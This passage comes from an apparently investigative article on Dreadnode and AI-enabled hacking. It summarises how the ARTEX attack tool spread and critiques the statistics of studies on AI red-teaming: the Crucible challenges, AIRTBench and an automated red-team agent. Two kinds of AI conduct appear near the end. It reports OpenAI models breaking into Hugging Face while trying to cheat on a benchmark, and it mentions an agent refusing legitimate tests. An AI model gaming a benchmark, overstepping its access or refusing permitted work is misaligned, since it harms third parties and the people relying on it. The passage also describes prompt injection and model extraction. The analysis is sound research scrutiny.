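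Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that people kept using copies and a paid edition, and that one copy contained a backdoor. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarizes CrowdStrike's findings on one group that used the tool against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, starting on 17 October. A human operator still directed the campaign, but no human team could have attacked that many targets by hand in that time.

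TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* argues that these tools succeed by persistently trying many ordinary weaknesses and following up whatever works, rather than through brilliant new attacks. Organisations that relied on attackers not having the time to do this are now more exposed.

BushidoToken (*Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*, 2026) found that smaller gangs were experimenting with AI agents while the leading ransomware groups mostly were not. The leading groups usually buy access to a company from a broker, so they have little need for a tool that is mainly good at breaking in. Once inside, they need to avoid detection, and current agents are easy to detect. Sending commands through a commercial AI service also risks exposing them to the police.

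The cost of the models seems unlikely to deter attackers much, though BushidoToken lists it as another deterrent. In the same article, one small gang spent just over $7,000, and two members of established groups spent about $4,500 and $23,900. A successful ransom can reach seven figures. BushidoToken's other reasons are more convincing, but they could weaken quickly as agents get better at working undetected inside a network. For now, AI agents seem to help weak attackers more than strong ones, as public malware loaders did before them.

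The criminals in these accounts used tools made by developers other than Dreadnode. Dreadnode can also refuse a customer or close an account on its hosted platform, whereas Autumn-27 could not cut off people who already had copies of ARTEX. But Dreadnode has no such control over Rigging, which anyone can download, and little over offline installations.

Decibel asked the founders about the danger. Pearce replied that attack and defence would both become autonomous, and that Dreadnode wanted people with good intentions to have these abilities. He expected agents to soon carry out whole attacks, from the first phishing email to full control of an account, and said defences would need automated responses to match. He didn't say how Dreadnode would choose its customers or keep its tools from leaking.

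Events have supported much of this reply. Talos warns that agents can move too fast for people to notice and stop them, and recommends that defenders use AI as well. TrustedSec thinks defenders can learn a lot by running the attackers' tools themselves. But a test only lists weaknesses, and somebody still has to fix them. An organisation that already knows of more faults than its staff can fix gains little from an agent that finds more, while an attacker with the same agent needs only one. The founders' argument is therefore stronger for well-staffed organisations than for the small ones that cheap attacks are most likely to reach.

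## Studies of AI hacking that Landers co-authored

Landers co-authored three papers on attacking AI systems, which Dreadnode published between April 2025 and May 2026. The first two use data from Crucible, the company's free online collection of capture-the-flag challenges in attacking AI systems.

### How a Crucible challenge works

Each challenge is a small web application with an AI system inside it and a goal for the player. In a simple challenge, like the one Dawson's Rigging agent solved, the player has to get a secret out of a chatbot. Other targets can look things up in a database or run commands on a computer, and some are image classifiers or other programs that aren't language models. Players can type into a chat window or write a program that sends messages, and Dreadnode supplies example code. A successful attack produces the flag, a long string that the player submits to Crucible.

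The flag is a clear test because nobody has to judge whether an attack was good enough. Dreadnode signs each flag cryptographically, so its software can verify it and players can't invent a valid one. In the second study, twelve language models submitted a total of 73,182 wrong flags, many of them made up, and none counted as a success.

But a flag doesn't show how the player got it, so reward hacking is still possible. And a player who gets most of the way to a flag scores nothing.

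### Landers's place among the authors

Rob Mulla is marked as lead author of the April 2025 paper. His co-authors are Ads Dawson, Vincent Abruzzo, Brian Greunke, Landers, Brad Palm and Will Pearce, in that order. Dawson is listed first on the June 2025 paper, followed by Mulla, Landers and Shane Caldwell. Landers is the last of three authors on the May 2026 paper, after Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda and Pearce.

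Landers is not listed as lead author on any of the papers, and the author lists don't show what he contributed. The June 2025 paper lists his job as chief technology officer and his GitHub account as monoxgas, which is evidence that the account's work on Dreadnode's development kit is his. The agent in the May 2026 paper runs on the same kit, so his code probably matters more to that paper than his place in the author list suggests.

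### People who automated their attacks

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days, ending on 21 March 2025. All the targets were language models, most of them already old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fewer than 2% of attempts produced a flag, and 41% of users solved no challenges.

The authors mainly counted user-challenge pairs. A pair is everything one person did on one challenge, so someone who tried four challenges appears four times. They compared pairs in which the person used a program for at least some of the work with pairs in which the person did everything by hand. The paper's totals and percentages give these counts:

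| Approach | Pairs | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated only | 160 | 123 | 76.9% |
| Mixed | 187 | 118 | 63.1% |
| All with some automation | 347 | 241 | 69.5% |
| Manual only | 6,280 | 2,992 | 47.6% |

The 69.5% success rate for automation therefore combines two groups with quite different results. The authors recommend a mixed approach, in which people think of ideas and programs try many variations of them, but the mixed group did worse than the fully automated one. This doesn't refute the advice, since people may have switched methods because they were stuck on something hard, but the advice rests more on the authors' reasoning than on the measured success rates.

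They also write that only 5.2% of users automated. The figure is really the share of pairs, 347 out of 6,627.

### Why the gap doesn't measure the effect of automation

The study can't show how much of the gap of about 22 percentage points came from writing a program, because users chose whether to automate, and those who did were probably different from the rest.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 500 pairs belong to stubborn players, who solve 70% of challenges with or without automation, and 500 belong to casual players, who solve 25%. Only the stubborn players write programs, in 50 of their pairs. The automated success rate is then 70%, and the manual rate is (450 × 70% + 500 × 25%) ÷ 950, or about 46%. The gap is 24 points, slightly larger than the real one, even though automation had no effect on success.

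Something like this probably explains part of the real gap. The median user sent only 18 messages in total, while the most active sent 37,698. A user who typed a few lines and left counts as a manual failure, whereas anyone who wrote a program could at least code and had probably decided to stay for a while.

The labels are also uncertain, because users didn't report how they worked and the researchers had to infer it from each session, meaning a run of messages with no gap longer than five minutes. They first labeled sessions of more than 1,000 messages as automated and those of ten or fewer as manual. For less obvious cases they used a trained classifier and then two language models, and they counted a session as automated if either model classified it that way. They admit that this probably mislabels some manual sessions.

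The rules define automation partly by the number of messages sent. People who send more messages have more chances to succeed, so some of automation's advantage may come from trying more often. A defender may not care about the distinction, because a program can easily make a thousand attempts. Mulla and colleagues describe one program that got its flag on its 614th message, long after most people would have given up.

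The choice of challenges explains less of the gap. Automated pairs had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the gap doesn't come only from people automating the easy ones, though some of these comparisons rest on a single automated solution. Automation probably helps, but this study can't show how much. That would take an experiment that randomly assigned players to work by hand or with a program and gave both groups the same time.

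### Speed, and the size of the sample

Manual players were often faster when they succeeded. The authors report that they were 5.2 times faster in median cases, but the two medians given, 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, give a ratio of 7.7. The authors also report a median of 22 minutes for all successful users, which is hard to reconcile with 1.5 minutes when more than nine in ten solutions were manual. They must have measured time in more than one way.

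The authors point out that the comparison favours manual work. Someone who can solve a challenge in two minutes has no reason to write a program for it, so quick solutions end up in the manual group and slow ones in the automated group.

The sample is also smaller than the founders' description of Crucible to their investor suggests. They told Decibel that it had attracted "thousands of participants" and collected about 10 million data points, roughly 47 times the number of attempts in the study. The figures can both be right, because Crucible also has challenges that don't involve language models, and the founders, unlike the researchers, didn't describe what they counted.

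### Testing models on the same platform

For the second study, Dreadnode gave the challenges to language models and controlled the conditions itself. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models on 70 challenges. Each model received the same description and starter code as a human player. It then wrote code, saw the result and tried again, for up to 100 steps. Each model normally had ten separate runs at every challenge and couldn't give up early.

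This design avoids the main weakness of the first study, since no model chose which challenges to attempt or how long to persist. The challenges were also more varied. Twenty-eight involved prompt injection, while others required the model to fool an image classifier or reconstruct hidden training data. One easy challenge involved model extraction, the technique Landers and Pearce had used on Proofpoint's filter. The six best models solved it in at least nine runs out of ten.

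Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43 challenges and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the best of the models that the authors consider truly open-source, solved 7. That score understates how well open models did, because DeepSeek R1, which the authors also list as open, solved 29. Twenty-four challenges went unsolved by all twelve models.

The paper gives two success rates for Claude, 61% and 46.9%. The first is the share of challenges Claude solved in at least one run (43 of 70), and the second is the share of all runs that succeeded (328 of 700). A model that solved one challenge in all ten runs and another in only one of ten would score 100% on the first measure and 55% on the second.

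An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, so the 61% figure is the better guide to what Claude could eventually break. The 46.9% figure is better for predicting the result of a single run. Claude succeeded in about three out of four runs on the 43 challenges it solved at least once.

### Limits of the benchmark

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 during the study, so the model averaged 5.2 runs per challenge. Its total of 34 solved challenges therefore understates its performance. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each run, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, over ten runs, but only 41% over five. The success rate over all runs doesn't have this bias, and on that measure GPT-4.5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36.9% to 34.3%.

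Almost all the challenges were public, and the agents had internet access, so a model could have seen a solution in its training data or looked one up. There is slight evidence that this didn't happen with every challenge, since none of the twelve models solved a database challenge for which the April paper printed a successful message. But Dreadnode had replaced the language model behind that challenge in March, so the old message may no longer have worked.

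Internet access has since proved dangerous in practice in such tests. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The scores also depend on the program that connected each model to its tools. A model had to put its code between exact markers, and mistakes in the markers could stop the code from running. The small Qwen model made such a mistake in 697 of its 700 runs, so its score of two solved challenges is weak evidence of whether it could hack.

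The paper's weakest claim is that agents were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges. The human times appear to run from a player's first message to the successful one, including meals, nights and weeks away. By this measure, people took an average of 41.6 hours on one easy challenge, while the models took about a minute. In the first study, the median manual solution took a minute and a half.

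### What later models achieve

These results are for models from early 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now. Dreadnode last updated the public AIRTBench data on 17 June 2025, and no scores for later models on the same test have turned up.

The closest comparison by method is OpenAI's set of professional capture-the-flag challenges, which cover ordinary hacking instead of attacks on AI. In June 2026, Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on these challenges. That score allows twelve tries at each challenge, so it is comparable to Claude's 61%, which allowed ten, and not to the 46.9%. The two sets of challenges differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

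*GPT-Red* (2026) is more relevant to attacks on AI systems. It describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically to attack other models. On a set of prompt-injection challenges from 2025, this model succeeded much more often than human red-teamers. This comparison of success rates is stronger evidence of an advantage over people than AIRTBench's comparison of solving times. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones, so the targets were improving too.

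By mid-2026 the best models scored so high on fixed challenges that the tests barely distinguished between them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes that capture-the-flag tests may be near this point and recommends adding defenders who fight back. A co-founder of Armadin told Axios, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), that his company's agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, but he thought the field was still very far from measuring whether agents could do something dangerous in a real environment.

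High scores may also partly reflect preparation for the test. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, suggested in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. AIRTBench could have the same problem because most of its challenges are public. Dreadnode can add new challenges, as NIST, the American standards agency, recommends for security tests in general, but this would make new scores harder to compare with earlier ones.

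### An agent that sets up the tests

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, May 2026) describes an agent that automates much of AI red teaming. The operator explains in ordinary language what to test. The agent then chooses attacks from a library, runs them and reports the results, so the operator doesn't have to write code.

The authors tested the agent on Llama 4 Scout, which solved seven challenges in AIRTBench. The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours, with a reported success rate of about 85%.

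That rate looks too high. It matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks, but in the paper's breakdown, 401 attacks succeeded fully, 20 succeeded partially and 253 were refused. The full and partial successes total 421, or 62% of the attacks. The other 152 findings match the number the system rated low in severity, so the headline rate appears to include replies in which the model refused.

These tests had no flag to show whether an attack had succeeded. The same language model that wrote the attacks also judged the replies. Dreadnode lets a person review and correct the judgements, which helps, but reviewing hundreds of results takes time.

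The authors also claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours. They measured the three hours, but they didn't time human experts on the same job, and they acknowledge that they haven't formally compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They expect a full assessment to take days. Dheekonda told Help Net Security, in *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, that skilled people were still better at long, subtle attacks and at new kinds of targets. He also said that the agent sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests because the model running it treated the request as harmful.

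The paper reproduces some of the harmful material that Llama 4 Scout generated, and Dheekonda said he had not coordinated with Meta before publication. A warning would have achieved less than the one about the Azure flaw, because Meta can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, but it could have helped Meta prepare its next version.
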